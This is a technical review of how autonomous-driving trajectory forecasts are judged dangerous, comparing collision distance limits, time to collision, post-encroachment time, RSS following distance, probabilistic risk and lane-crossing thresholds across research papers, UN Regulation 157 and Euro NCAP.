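Researchers set very different limits for "too close" and measure different things. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (Seo, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tests a model for robots that move among pedestrians. *SG-CADVLM* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns crash reports into simulated scenes and grades how critical each one is.

| Study | Paths it compares | Limit |
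|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | A parked car's forecast and the ego vehicle's original plan | Outlines overlap |
| Schumann and colleagues | A turning car's forecast or altered path and the ego vehicle's recorded path | Outlines overlap |
| Selzer and Flohr | Predicted paths of different road users | A "safety threshold" with no stated value |
| Seo and colleagues | A robot's plan and pedestrians' recorded paths | 0.6 m between points |
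| Zhao and colleagues | Simulated vehicles | 2.0 m |

Overlap is the easiest limit to justify because it means contact. But it allows no margin, so a predicted path that clears the ego vehicle by 1 cm counts as safe. Recorded positions are often off by more than that, and a small error in a vehicle's size or heading can change whether an overlap is found.

Seo and colleagues took their 0.6 m threshold from an earlier paper's test set-up and give no other reason for it. It is sensible for two pedestrians, or a pedestrian and a small robot, because at that distance their bodies would be touching or nearly so. It is too small for cars, since two cars side by side with their centres 0.6 m apart would overlap by 1.1 m. In the running example, the cars collide even though their centres never come that close.

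The paper also defines its collision rate in two ways. In the main text, it is the fraction of the robot's planned positions that are too close to someone. In the supplement's formula, it is the fraction of plans with at least one such position. If exactly one of the 12 positions in every plan were too close, the rate would be about 8% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

The reported collision rates are also low. On one dataset, a model whose plans had an ADE of 5.13 m had a collision rate of 0.52%, and a model with an ADE of 1.00 m had a rate of 0.55%. By the formula in the supplement, each rate amounts to about four of the 748 test samples, so the collision rate can't distinguish the two models, even though one plans paths that average about five metres from the human's.

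Selzer and Flohr don't state how close a predicted path must come to count as a collision, but they take their collision score from the paper that introduced ScePT, the prediction model they test. Lou and colleagues take their criterion from the same paper and describe it as an overlap of the vehicles' outlines, so Selzer and Flohr's threshold may be zero. When Selzer and Flohr added their drone recordings from Germany and San Francisco to the nuScenes training data, the average displacement error (ADE) for pedestrians on nuScenes fell from 0.22 to 0.19 m, but the collision score rose from 0.116% to 0.217%. For vehicles, both measures improved.

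They warn that the pedestrian score may be unreliable, because in crowds the boxes around people are imprecise and have a fixed size. Any test based on overlap has this weakness. If the boxes are 20 cm too wide, two friends walking side by side will appear to collide. It's hard to tell how much of the increase comes from the boxes and how much from worse forecasts.

A limit of 2.0 m measured between outlines has the opposite problem. In the running example, two cars in neighbouring lanes have exactly 2.0 m between them. If the lanes were 3.5 m wide, the gap would be 1.8 m and every car in the next lane would count as too close. Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem by combining distance with other criteria. A scene gets three points for a distance below 2.0 m but needs ten to count as critical.

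None of these studies derives its distance limit from data on near misses or braking. Reporting results at several limits would be a simple improvement. If a model's missed intrusions rise steeply between 0 and 0.5 m, many of its forecasts were nearly collisions, which a test for overlap alone would not show.

### Collisions between two points

Even with a good distance limit, a forecast can miss a collision that falls between two of its points. Suppose the ego vehicle and another car cross at right angles, both at 50 km/h, and reach the crossing point at the same moment. If the forecast paths continue through each other, the cars' outlines overlap for only 0.45 seconds. The points in nuScenes are half a second apart, so there is about an 11% chance that none falls within the overlap. If one car arrives 0.3 seconds later than the other, the overlap lasts 0.15 seconds and the chance of missing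 it rises to 71%. The Waymo and Argoverse datasets have a point every tenth of a second, which is frequent enough to detect both collisions every time.

The remedy is to estimate the positions between points. Let r be the position of the other car relative to the ego vehicle at one step, and w the change in r by the next step. If both cars move steadily in between, they are closest at the fraction

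s = −(r · w) / (w · w)

of the way through the step. If s is below 0, use 0, and if it is above 1, use 1. The smallest distance between the centres is then |r + s·w|.

In the crossing example, r might be (4, −3) m at one step and (−3, 4) m at the next, so w is (−7, 7) m. At both steps the centres are 5 m apart and the outlines don't overlap. But the centres are closest halfway between the steps, at s = 0.5, when the relative position is (0.5, 0.5) m and they are about 0.7 m apart. The software can confirm the collision by checking the outlines at that moment, or at many moments between the two steps.

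Checking only the recorded points is less of a problem at walking speeds, but it can still miss close passes. Seo and colleagues' data has 2.5 points a second, so a robot and a pedestrian walking towards each other at 1.4 m/s each move 1.12 m relative to each other between points. If their paths are 0.5 m apart sideways, they are within the 0.6 m limit for only 0.66 m of relative movement, so the check would miss about four in ten such encounters.

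### Time to collision

How dangerous a given distance is depends on the car's speed. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs less than 3 m to stop from 20 km/h, so a stationary van 10 m ahead is not much of a threat. From 50 km/h, the car needs 16 m and will hit the van.

*Time to collision* (TTC) takes speed into account by dividing the gap by the speed at which it is closing:

TTC = gap / closing speed

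Time to collision (TTC) is undefined when the gap is constant or growing. In case A, the predicted gap starts at 2.0 m and closes at 1.2 m/s, so the TTC is 1.7 seconds. In case D, the forecast gives no TTC because it predicts that the neighbour will go straight, but the true TTC is 1.7 seconds. A system that also calculated TTC from the neighbour's measured movement instead of the forecast could detect the drift soon after it began. With a TTC limit of 1.0 second, it would react about 0.7 seconds into the drift.

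Zhao and colleagues use a version that divides the distance by the size of the relative velocity, regardless of its direction, which removes much of the benefit. In case B the neighbour drifts away at 1.2 m/s, and in case C it pulls ahead at 1.2 m/s. At the start of the forecast, this formula gives 1.7 seconds for both, the same as for case A.

Their results also suggest that this version does not discriminate well. They compared their simulated scenes with those from an earlier method:

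| Average over the scenes | Earlier method | SG-CADVLM |
|---|---|---|
| Collision probability | 0.9% | 16.5% |
| Smallest distance | 7.1 m | 4.3 m |
| TTC | 0.31 s | 0.24 s |
| Post-encroachment time | 6.12 s | 1.34 s |

Zhao and colleagues treat a time to collision (TTC) below 1.0 second as critical. Both averages are far below that threshold, although collisions were 18 times as common in one set of scenes as in the other.

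They base their limit on research into traffic conflicts, which they credit with two rules, of 3 seconds and 1 second. We can check these against braking distances. A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v and brakes at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so it must start braking when the time to collision (TTC) is at least v/(2b). With braking at 6 metres per second squared, this is 0.7 seconds at 30 km/h, 1.2 seconds at 50 km/h and 2.3 seconds at 100 km/h. A car at 50 km/h that starts braking at that rate when the TTC is 1 second will therefore hit the obstacle. A limit of 3 seconds is enough up to about 130 km/h, provided the car reacts at once. A TTC limit is easier to defend than a fixed distance, but the right TTC limit still depends on speed.

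### Post-encroachment time

For paths that cross, the order and timing of the two vehicles matter more than the distance between them. *Post-encroachment time* (PET) is the time between the first vehicle leaving the area where the paths cross and the second vehicle entering it:

PET = time the second vehicle enters − time the first vehicle leaves

In the earlier example, another car crosses two seconds from now at 18 km/h, and the ego vehicle arrives after five seconds. If both are the size of the cars in the running example, the other car clears the ego vehicle's path after 2.6 seconds and the ego vehicle enters the area after 4.8 seconds. The PET is therefore 2.2 seconds, above the 1.5-second limit that Zhao and colleagues use. But if the other car sets off two seconds later than forecast, the PET falls to about 0.2 seconds. At 18 km/h, that delay is a longitudinal error of 10 m. The same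 error would be harmless if the ego vehicle were arriving ten seconds later.

Zhao and colleagues define PET as the absolute difference between the time the ego vehicle leaves the conflict area and the time the other vehicle enters it. Taking the absolute value can make a collision look like a near miss. If the other vehicle enters half a second before the ego vehicle leaves, both are in the area at once, but the formula gives 0.5 seconds, the same as if the other vehicle had entered half a second after the ego vehicle left. Subtracting the leaving time from the entry time and keeping the sign avoids this problem, because a negative value then means the vehicles were in the area at the same time.

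PET is less useful for cases A and D because the two cars drive side by side in the same direction, so there is no small crossing area for one to leave before the other enters. PET also can't be calculated unless both vehicles pass through the area. If the ego vehicle brakes to a stop before the junction, there is no PET value, however dangerous the forecast error was.

### A minimum following distance

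TTC is known to miss the danger of following too closely at a matched speed. If the ego vehicle is 5 m behind another car and both are travelling at 100 km/h, the closing speed is zero, so there is no TTC. A forecast that the car ahead will continue at 100 km/h therefore gives no reason for concern, but if that car brakes hard, a crash is almost certain.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, covers this case. It sets the smallest following distance at which the car behind can still stop if the one in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

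d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here vᵣ is the speed of the car behind, v_f the speed of the car in front and ρ the response time. During the response time, the car behind may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

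Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 6 for the car behind and 8 for the car in front. Then

d = 6.9 + 0.25 + 18.5 − 12.1 ≈ 13.6 m

With the same assumptions, other speeds give:

| Speed of both cars | Minimum distance | The same distance as a time gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 4.7 m | 0.8 s |
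| 50 km/h | 13.6 m | 1.0 s |
| 100 km/h | 34.9 m | 1.3 s |

The minimum distance gives a way to judge longitudinal errors. Suppose the self-driving car and the car ahead are both doing 50 km/h, and the predicted gap between them is 15 m but the actual gap will be 12 m. The 3 m error matters because the actual gap is below the minimum and the predicted gap is not. If the predicted gap were 40 m and the actual gap 37 m, the same error would not matter.

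RSS also protects against some forecast errors. It assumes that the car in front may brake hard at any time, so a planner that keeps this distance doesn't need a forecast of when the braking will start. RSS has a similar rule for sideways distance and treats a situation as dangerous only if both distances are too small. Otherwise, every car alongside in the next lane would count as a danger.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the car behind can be relied on to brake at only 4 metres per second squared, perhaps because the road is wet, the minimum at 50 km/h rises from 13.6 to 22.8 m. A response time of one second instead of half a second would raise the original 13.6 m to 23.9 m. RSS replaces an arbitrary distance with assumptions about braking and reaction that engineers can test, but they still have to decide how cautious those assumptions should be.

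### Scoring how a collision would happen

Checking only for overlap does not distinguish a light scrape from a crash at full speed. In *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose measures that also cover when and how hard the vehicles hit each other. They put volunteers in a driving simulator where other cars suddenly braked, cut in or merged. Of the 1,879 events they kept, 38% ended in a collision.

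The *collision miss rate* is the share of these collisions in which none of a model's predicted paths runs into the other vehicle. An error in the predicted time of the collision counts as a miss if it exceeds 0.25 seconds, and an error in the relative speed at impact counts as a miss if it exceeds 2.5 m/s (9 km/h). For events without a collision, the predicted risk is compared with the true risk, using a score that combines the chance of a crash with its likely severity.

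These measures can change which model looks best. GRU, a simple neural network, had a lower minADE than a constant velocity model in three of the four groups of events. But its most likely path missed 58.8% of the collisions, compared with 32.0% for constant velocity. Even when a collision in any of its six paths counted, GRU missed 36.1%. Constant velocity probably missed fewer because a car that keeps its speed and direction runs straight into whatever is in front of it. The model would therefore also predict many collisions in events where the driver avoided the other car, and the collision miss rate doesn't count these false alarms.

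Wang and colleagues instead emphasise a comparison with another model, HPNet, writing that MTR outperformed it on most standard measures and did worse on most of the new ones. In their table, however, each model does better on eight of the 16 standard measures. In the events that ended in a collision, MTR had the lower minADE and minFDE in every group, but its most likely path missed 23.7% of collisions, compared with 21.1% for HPNet. Because this difference is small, the comparison with GRU is better evidence that lower displacement error does not always mean fewer missed collisions.

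### When the forecast is uncertain

So far, each forecast has had one distance. If a model outputs several paths with probabilities, it is more useful to calculate the probability that the road user comes too close:

P = the sum of the probabilities of all paths whose minimum distance is below the limit

The earlier model gives the drift in case D a probability of only 5%. Its most likely path leaves a gap of 2.0 m, the smallest gap across all six paths is zero, and P is 5%. Judging the error by the most likely path alone misses the danger, while using the smallest gap treats a 5% chance as a certainty.

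A wider predicted gap can carry more risk than a narrow one. Suppose the errors in the sideways gap follow a bell curve. If the predicted gap is 2.0 m and the standard deviation is 1.0 m, the chance of contact (an actual gap of zero or less) is 2.3%. If the predicted gap is 1.0 m and the standard deviation is 0.3 m, the chance is only 0.04%. A distance limit of 1.5 m would flag only the 1.0 m gap, although contact is over 50 times as likely with the 2.0 m gap.

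Adding up the probabilities of contact at each step can overstate the probability for the whole forecast, because the same possible path may collide at several steps. If the chance of contact is 2% at each of six steps, the total could be anywhere from 2%, if the same paths collide every time, to 12%, if different paths collide each time. Schumann and colleagues avoid this problem by taking 100 equally likely paths and counting each one once if it collides at any step. But 100 paths are too few to estimate the probability of rare collisions. If none of them collides, the model's own probability of a collision could still be as high as about 3%.

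Engineers have to choose two limits, one for distance and one for probability, and the probability limit trades missed intrusions against phantom ones. They also need to know whether the probabilities are right. A single event can't show this, because something forecast at 5% can still happen. Over many forecasts of 5%, the road user should come too close about one time in 20. In Schumann and colleagues' altered scenes, the model gave collisions a probability of about 2%, but 72% of the cars collided.

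Wang and colleagues estimated the probability of a collision from the paths their model predicted. The estimate averaged 79% in events that ended in a collision, 28% in events that didn't, and 55% overall. These figures imply that about 53% of the test events were collisions, so the overall average was close to the actual collision rate.

That is encouraging, but these were all emergencies, and more than half ended in a crash. In ordinary traffic, almost no encounters end that way. A car passes hundreds of vehicles in an hour, so a model that gave each one even a 1% chance of collision would predict several collisions an hour that never happen. Wang and colleagues didn't test their model on normal driving, so we don't know what probabilities it would give there.

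## When does a predicted lane crossing count as dangerous?

Checking whether a car crosses a lane line is a simpler test than measuring distance. Two cars that stay in their own lanes don't hit each other side to side, so it matters if a forecast wrongly predicts that a car will cross a line or that it will stay in its lane. Researchers, regulators and consumer testers all use lane-crossing criteria, but they set the limit in different places.

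### Splitting an error by direction

A lane test needs the direction of an error, which ADE and FDE leave out. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore added four measures: the average deviation to the left, to the right, to the front and to the rear. The formula is the same for each:

D = [(p₁ − s₁) · r₁ + (p₂ − s₂) · r₂ + … + (p_T − s_T) · r_T] / T

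Here pₜ is the predicted position at step t, sₜ is the true position, and rₜ is an arrow of length 1 in the chosen direction. The dot product gives the part of the error in that direction. "Front" is the direction from one true position to the next, and "left" is at right angles to it. If a forecast puts a car 3 m ahead of its true position and 1 m to the left, the longitudinal error is 3 m, the lateral error is 1 m, and the displacement error is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 m.

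The result is signed, so a deviation of 2 m to the left equals a deviation of −2 m to the right. In the running example, the ego vehicle is in the left lane and its neighbour is slightly ahead in the right lane. All four forecasts for the neighbour have an ADE of 2.1 m, but the average deviation is 2.1 m to the left in case A and 2.1 m forward in case C.

In cases B and D, the forecast is 2.1 m to the right of the neighbour's true path. The error is harmless in B, where the forecast drifts right while the neighbour goes straight. In D, the forecast goes straight, but the neighbour drifts left and collides with the ego vehicle. Because the error is the same in both cases, researchers have to compare each path with the lane lines to tell them apart.

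Signed errors also cancel when researchers average them. On the Apolloscape dataset, a prediction model called GRIP++ had an ADE of 1.97 m, but its average deviation to the left was −0.01 m because its errors to the left and right, though not close to zero, were about equally large. The formula also works badly for a stationary vehicle, because two successive recorded positions are almost identical and noise determines which way is "front".

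### Three thresholds

A car 1.7 m wide in the middle of a lane 3.7 m wide has (3.7 − 1.7) / 2 = 1.0 m of free space on each side. Its centre is 3.7 / 2 = 1.85 m from the line, so the car has to move 1.85 + 0.85 = 2.7 m sideways before all of it is across.

| Sideways movement | Position of the car | First point of forecast A beyond this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | Its side touches the line | 1.0 s |
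| 1.85 m | Its centre crosses the line | 2.0 s |
| 2.7 m | The whole car is in the next lane | 2.5 s |

Forecast A has a point every half second, so these times are rough. At 1.5 seconds, the predicted neighbour has moved 1.8 m, 5 cm short of the second threshold. If it moves at a constant speed between points, it crosses the three thresholds at 0.83, 1.54 and 2.25 seconds.

The two cars start with 2.0 m between their sides, so they touch after 2.0 m of drift, and none of these thresholds falls at that point. A rule that required the whole car to be across the line would flag the danger only after the crash. The half-lane threshold comes 15 cm before contact, but only because of the dimensions in this example. A bus 2.5 m wide that started in the middle of the right lane would have only 1.6 m between its side and the ego vehicle, so it would hit the ego vehicle before its centre reached the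 line. Two 1.7 m wide cars would also touch before the drifting car's centre reached the line if the lanes were narrower than 3.4 m, as many city lanes are.

The thresholds also assume that the neighbouring car is actually in the middle of its lane. If it is already half a metre left of centre, an error of another half metre to the left puts its predicted side on the line. Checking the predicted position against a map of the lanes is therefore better than comparing the error with a fixed limit.

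### Where the half-lane figure comes from

Based on their case studies, Zhang and colleagues proposed that a deviation of more than half a lane width is very likely to affect the self-driving car. They reasoned that if the average deviation exceeds 1.85 m, the last predicted position is probably in another lane.

They then used the 1.85 m threshold to count failures. They deliberately perturbed the input to three prediction models from 2019 and 2020, using 100 scenes from each of three datasets. On average, ADE rose by 167% and FDE by 150%. The average deviation was 2.03 m across the road and 3.84 m along it, and 62.2% of cases exceeded the threshold.

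The 62.2% may overstate lane crossings, because Zhang and colleagues give it directly after the averages for both directions and don't limit it to lateral errors. A deviation of 1.85 m along the road doesn't put a car in another lane. The figure also refers to single forecasts. On Apolloscape, 53.6% of deviations exceeded the threshold when the disturbance affected one forecast, but only 22% did when it had to affect every forecast for three seconds. The lower figure is more relevant to danger, because a car that makes a new forecast several times a second can often recover from one bad forecast. Neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary driving, since both come from old models under deliberate disturbance.

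### A hard brake below the threshold

The main case study in the same paper doesn't fit the 1.85 m threshold. A car was driving alongside the self-driving car, much like the neighbour in case A, and GRIP++ predicted its path with a lateral deviation of only 0.18 m. With the disturbance, the average deviation towards the self-driving car rose to 1.27 m. This is well below the threshold, but the predicted path now crossed the self-driving car's. Using the planning rules in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, Zhang and colleagues calculated that the self-driving car would brake at 12 metres per second squared, which is about twice the rate of firm braking and more than most road cars can manage.

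The explanation is that an average deviation understates the final one. If a deviation grows steadily over T points, then

average = final × (T + 1) / (2T)

The Apolloscape forecasts have six points over three seconds, so the average deviation is 7/12 of the final deviation. An average of 1.27 m means a final deviation of about 2.2 m, which puts the car's centre over the line, as does any average above 1.08 m. An average of 1.85 m means a final deviation of 3.2 m, which puts the whole car in the next lane. For finding forecasts that end in another lane, 1.85 m is therefore the right limit for the final deviation but much too high for the average.

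Retraining the model to make it more robust reduced the deviation to 0.91 m and the required braking to 6 metres per second squared, but the predicted path still crossed the car's own path. With steady growth, 0.91 m would correspond to only 1.56 m at the end of the forecast, so the deviation probably grew faster towards the end. If it grew with the square of time, it would reach 2.2 m.

An appendix describes the opposite mistake. A car was moving into the self-driving car's lane, but the disturbed forecasts showed it going straight, with an average deviation of 1.22 m away from the self-driving car. The system recognised the lane change 2.5 seconds late. At 50 km/h a car travels 35 m in that time, more than twice its braking distance. Both examples of sideways deviation in the paper therefore average less than half a lane width, the limit that its case studies are supposed to support. Exceeding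 that limit may well be enough to cause trouble, but an average below it does not show that a prediction is safe.

### The United Nations' definition of a cut-in

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) defines when one vehicle has cut into another's lane. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 km/h. Under its definition, a cut-in occurs when the outside of the intruding vehicle's front tyre passes a line 0.3 m beyond the lane marking. In the running example, this happens after the neighbour has moved 1.3 m sideways, if we ignore the width of the marking and assume that the tyre is level with the side of the car. The neighbour reaches the half-lane threshold after another 0.55 m, which takes almost half a second at its drift of 1.2 m/s.

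The crossing alone does not decide whether the automated car has to avoid the collision. At that moment, the time to collision must be more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 metres per second squared only just avoids contact, and the rest allows for the response. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For a car closing at 10 m/s (36 km/h), the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. If the gap is 15 m, the car must avoid the crash, and it has 0.67 seconds in which to start braking. A forecast error that delays braking for longer than this causes a collision that the regulation requires the car to prevent.

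This clause applies only if the intruding vehicle is slower, so it doesn't cover case D, where the cars are side by side at the same speed. A separate clause requires the car to detect a vehicle beside it and, if necessary, adjust its speed or its position in the lane.

An annex to the regulation includes two models of a careful driver, which are used to decide which collisions are preventable. The first assumes that vehicles normally wander up to 0.375 m from the middle of their lane. Once a vehicle moves further than that, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a cut-in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The United Nations designed this model for cars that cut in ahead, but if we apply it to case D, the driver starts braking 1.46 seconds into the drift, and the cars touch at 1.67 seconds.

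That is too late, because the ego vehicle has to drop back 2.5 m to get clear, which takes 0.9 seconds when braking at 6 metres per second squared. Braking has to start within about 0.75 seconds, when the neighbour has moved only 0.9 m and has not yet touched the line. Waiting for the neighbour to cross the line would fail here, whichever threshold the car used. The car needs either a forecast of the crossing or a check that responds to the drift.

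The second model judges cut-ins by time instead of by the lane line. It compares the time the other vehicle needs to close the sideways gap with the time the automated car needs to get completely past, plus 0.1 seconds. Suppose the automated car is 20 m behind and closing at 10 m/s, and both cars are 4.5 m long. It needs 2.9 seconds to pass, so the limit is 3.0 seconds. A car 2.0 m to the side that drifts at 1.2 m/s will close the gap in 1.7 seconds and counts as a potential risk. At 0.6 m/s, it needs 3.3 seconds and doesn't count. The model then checks the distance along the road before it brakes. This test is closer to the distance and time measures than to a lane threshold, and it makes better use of a forecast because the forecast supplies the sideways speed.

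The cut-in definition appears to be current. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), which tracks changes to the regulation, lists four supplements up to 2025, on subjects such as data recording, magnetic interference and lane changes by heavy vehicles. None of their summaries mentions cut-ins. A UN working party approved further changes in September 2026 for a vote in March 2027, but GlobalAutoRegs lists only approval procedures and safety management as their subjects.

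Fewer new systems may have to meet the definition in future. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems in June 2026. The regulation relies on a safety case, a structured argument from the manufacturer that the risk is acceptable. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from the old one.

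### Distance to the lane edge in consumer tests

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, tests whether a car corrects its own drift. Its *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) uses the *distance to lane edge*, the sideways distance from the outer edge of the tyre to the edge of the road or the inner side of the lane marking. This distance is negative once the tyre has crossed. In road-edge tests, where the car drifts towards grass or gravel at 0.2 to 0.7 m/s, the limit is −0.1 m, so the tyre may go at most 10 cm over the edge.

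When the test includes an oncoming or overtaking vehicle, Euro NCAP drops this limit and requires only that the car doesn't hit that vehicle. If the vehicle is a motorcycle, the car must also stay more than 0.3 m away from a box around it. Dropping the limit is sensible because, when the danger is another road user rather than the edge itself, distance to the edge is only a substitute for distance to that road user.

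The oncoming test also shows how the half-lane threshold can fail. The target vehicle follows a path 1.5 m beyond the inner side of the centre line. If this path marks the middle of a vehicle 1.7 m wide, its near side is 0.65 m past the line. A test car of the same width would hit it head-on while its own centre was still 0.2 m short of the line, so a rule based on the car's centre would not even record a lane crossing.

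These limits apply to measured positions of real vehicles. Researchers could apply the −0.1 m limit to the path an end-to-end system plans for its own car, but the test conditions don't show how accurate a forecast of another road user's path needs to be.

### Off-road rate and drivable-area compliance

The simplest lane measures in prediction research check whether a forecast stays on the part of the map where vehicles can drive. *Off-road rate* is usually the share of predicted paths that leave this area, and *drivable-area compliance* is the share that stay inside it. Both can be computed without the ground truth. Schmidt, Monninger and colleagues (2023), in *LMR*, treat them as extra checks on forecast quality, not as replacements for distance measures.

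Measures that check whether a forecast stays on drivable road can fail a harmless forecast and pass dangerous ones. If the right lane in the running example is the outermost lane, forecast B fails because it takes the neighbour off the road, although it is harmless. Forecast A passes because it moves the neighbour into the ego vehicle's lane, which is drivable. Forecast D, which does not predict the collision, also passes, as does a forecast that puts a car in the oncoming lane. The measures are more useful for checking the ego vehicle's own planned path, where leaving the road is a real hazard, and for finding models that ignore the map.

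### Lane miss rate

Schmidt and colleagues, who work at Mercedes-Benz and Ulm University, designed the *lane miss rate* to check whether a forecast ends in the right lane. The calculation has three steps:

1. Assign the true endpoint to a lane, giving equal weight to its distance from the middle of the lane and to how well the vehicle's heading matches the lane's direction.
2. Assign the predicted endpoint in the same way, but allow several lanes if they fit almost equally well, as can happen where lanes overlap.
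3. Measure the distance between the two points along the lanes, moving only forwards or backwards and never sideways into a neighbouring lane.

The forecast is a hit if this distance is less than 0.7 m plus the distance the road user covers in 0.2 seconds at its average speed. The limit is 0.7 m for a stationary vehicle, 2.0 m at 24 km/h and 3.5 m at 50 km/h. If no route along the lanes connects the two points, the forecast is a miss. Schmidt and colleagues chose the limit to match the usual 2 m limit for miss rate at the average speed in their data, and did not base it on data about danger.

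They tested three prediction models on the validation scenes of Argoverse 2, counting only vehicles:

| Model | Miss rate, one path | Lane miss rate, one path | Miss rate, six paths | Lane miss rate, six paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAT-Pred | 75.7% | 74.3% | 42.6% | 44.3% |
| HiVT | 71.8% | 70.2% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| LaneGCN | 71.1% | 68.6% | 25.9% | 29.7% |

The models rank the same in every column, so switching to lanes would not change which of them looks best. But the lane and distance criteria disagree on some scenes. Schmidt and colleagues show three scenes in which at least one predicted endpoint was within 2 m of the true one but none was in the right lane, and three in which the lane was right but every endpoint was more than 2 m away. They don't report how many such scenes there are. Even the best model misses the right lane in 30% of scenes with six attempts, so most lane misses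 can't be dangerous.

For the running example, the table assumes that both cars are travelling at 60 km/h and that the right lane is the outermost one. The last column comes from a stricter test, which checks whether the forecast and the true path each enter the ego vehicle's lane.

| Case | Average deviation | Leaves the road? | Lane miss rate | Enters the ego vehicle's lane? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
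| A | 2.1 m left | No | Miss | Forecast only (phantom intrusion) |
| B | 2.1 m right | Yes | Miss | Neither |
| C | 2.1 m front | No | Hit | Neither |
| D | 2.1 m right | No | Miss | True path only (missed intrusion) |

The lane miss rate separates C from the others, but it gives the harmless B and the dangerous D the same result because it counts any wrong lane. At 50 km/h, C would also be a miss, since its final error of 3.6 m is just over the limit. Only the last column classifies all four cases correctly.

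The lane miss rate also checks only which lane the forecast's endpoint falls in. If forecast A drifted half as fast, it would end with the neighbour's centre 5 cm short of the line and its side 20 cm from the ego vehicle, but it would not count as a miss.

### Errors in the lines themselves

All of these tests assume that the line positions from the map or the camera are correct. If a detected line is 30 cm out of place, the 1.0 m margin in the running example becomes 0.7 or 1.3 m.

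The standard scores for lane detection don't help much in judging whether a predicted lane crossing is dangerous. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) points out that they rely on an unjustified 20-pixel limit and an unjustified accuracy cut-off of 0.85, and that they don't distinguish the lines of the car's own lane from other lane lines. A model can therefore get credit for finding a distant line that doesn't affect the steering.

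Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, compared the usual lane detection scores with one based on how far a car strays sideways when it steers by the detected lines. They found strongly negative correlations, of −0.55 or below, and concluded that some models that do better on the usual scores may drive worse. Similarly, a prediction with a lower displacement error may lead to worse driving.

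### Junctions and parked cars

Even with perfect maps, a line crossing can be a poor sign of danger. Many junctions have no lines across the middle. A map can add invisible lanes for each permitted turn, but these overlap, so a car can turn left across the ego vehicle's path without leaving its own lane. A lane test also doesn't measure timing. A forecast with the right route but the wrong time has no lateral error and crosses no line that the true path doesn't cross, yet in the earlier junction example a two-second delay was enough to turn a comfortable gap into a near miss.

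Conversely, a test that counts every crossing as a failure would penalise a car for passing a parked vehicle safely. Suppose a van takes up 1.2 m of a 3.7 m lane. A car 1.7 m wide fits in the remaining 2.5 m, but to leave 1.0 m between itself and the van, it has to cross the centre line by 0.2 m. On an empty road, crossing is the safer choice. The United Nations regulation permits such a crossing when a normal lane change isn't possible and the manoeuvre doesn't add to the risk. If the car goes more than 1.0 m over the line, it must also check the next lane for approaching vehicles, as it would for a full lane change.

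The same applies to forecasts for other road users. When an oncoming driver has to pass a parked van, a forecast that keeps the driver in lane is likely to be wrong, and the error may be less than a metre.

### Lane changes, oncoming traffic and braking

A neighbouring vehicle that signals and moves into the ego vehicle's lane 60 m ahead at the same speed endangers nobody, even though it crosses the line completely. A forecast that misses this move gets the lane wrong, but the ego vehicle has plenty of time to adjust.

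When the ego vehicle is the one changing lanes, a dangerous error may involve no line crossing by the other vehicle. Under the United Nations regulation, an ordinary lane change must not force a vehicle approaching from behind to brake at more than 3 metres per second squared. It must also leave a gap equal to the distance the automated car travels in one second. The other driver gets up to 1.4 seconds after the manoeuvre starts before the braking counts. Suppose the automated car is doing 100 km/h and the approaching car 130 km/h, a difference of 8.3 m/s. The required gap is

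8.3 × 1.4 + 8.3² / (2 × 3) + 27.8 ≈ 51 m

If the system puts the approaching car 55 m back when it is really 45 m back, it will start a lane change that the regulation forbids. The approaching car stays in its lane in both the forecast and reality.

The direction of traffic in the other lane also matters. Suppose two vehicles each cross 0.3 m into the ego vehicle's lane, 20 m ahead. The first is going the same way as the ego vehicle but 5 km/h slower, so the ego vehicle would take about 14 seconds to reach it. The second is oncoming at 50 km/h, and if the ego vehicle is also travelling at 50 km/h, they would meet in 0.7 seconds. Schmidt and colleagues use the oncoming lane as their example of why lateral errors can be more serious than longitudinal ones, but their measure counts a forecast in the oncoming lane as one miss, the same as a forecast in a neighbouring lane with traffic going the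 same way.

A lane-crossing test alone can miss errors in predicting braking, because a car can brake without leaving its lane. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a car was driving steadily about 10 m ahead of the self-driving car. The disturbance increased the average rearward deviation from 0.22 to 2.99 m and shortened one predicted path by half, and the self-driving car's planning rules required it to slow down. It is more dangerous if the car ahead brakes and the forecast has it continuing at a steady speed. That error grows quickly, but the predicted path stays in the correct lane, so a lane test has to be combined with a following-distance rule to detect it.

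### 62 crossings and no collisions

A recall by the robotaxi firm Zoox in December 2025 shows the difference between breaking a lane rule and being likely to crash. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers 332 vehicles whose software sometimes made them cross lane lines unnecessarily at or near junctions. On 26 August 2025, one robotaxi made a wide right turn, went partly into the opposing lane and stopped for a time in front of the oncoming lane. Zoox then searched its records up to 5 December and found 62 unnecessary crossings, some partial and some complete, none of which led to a collision.

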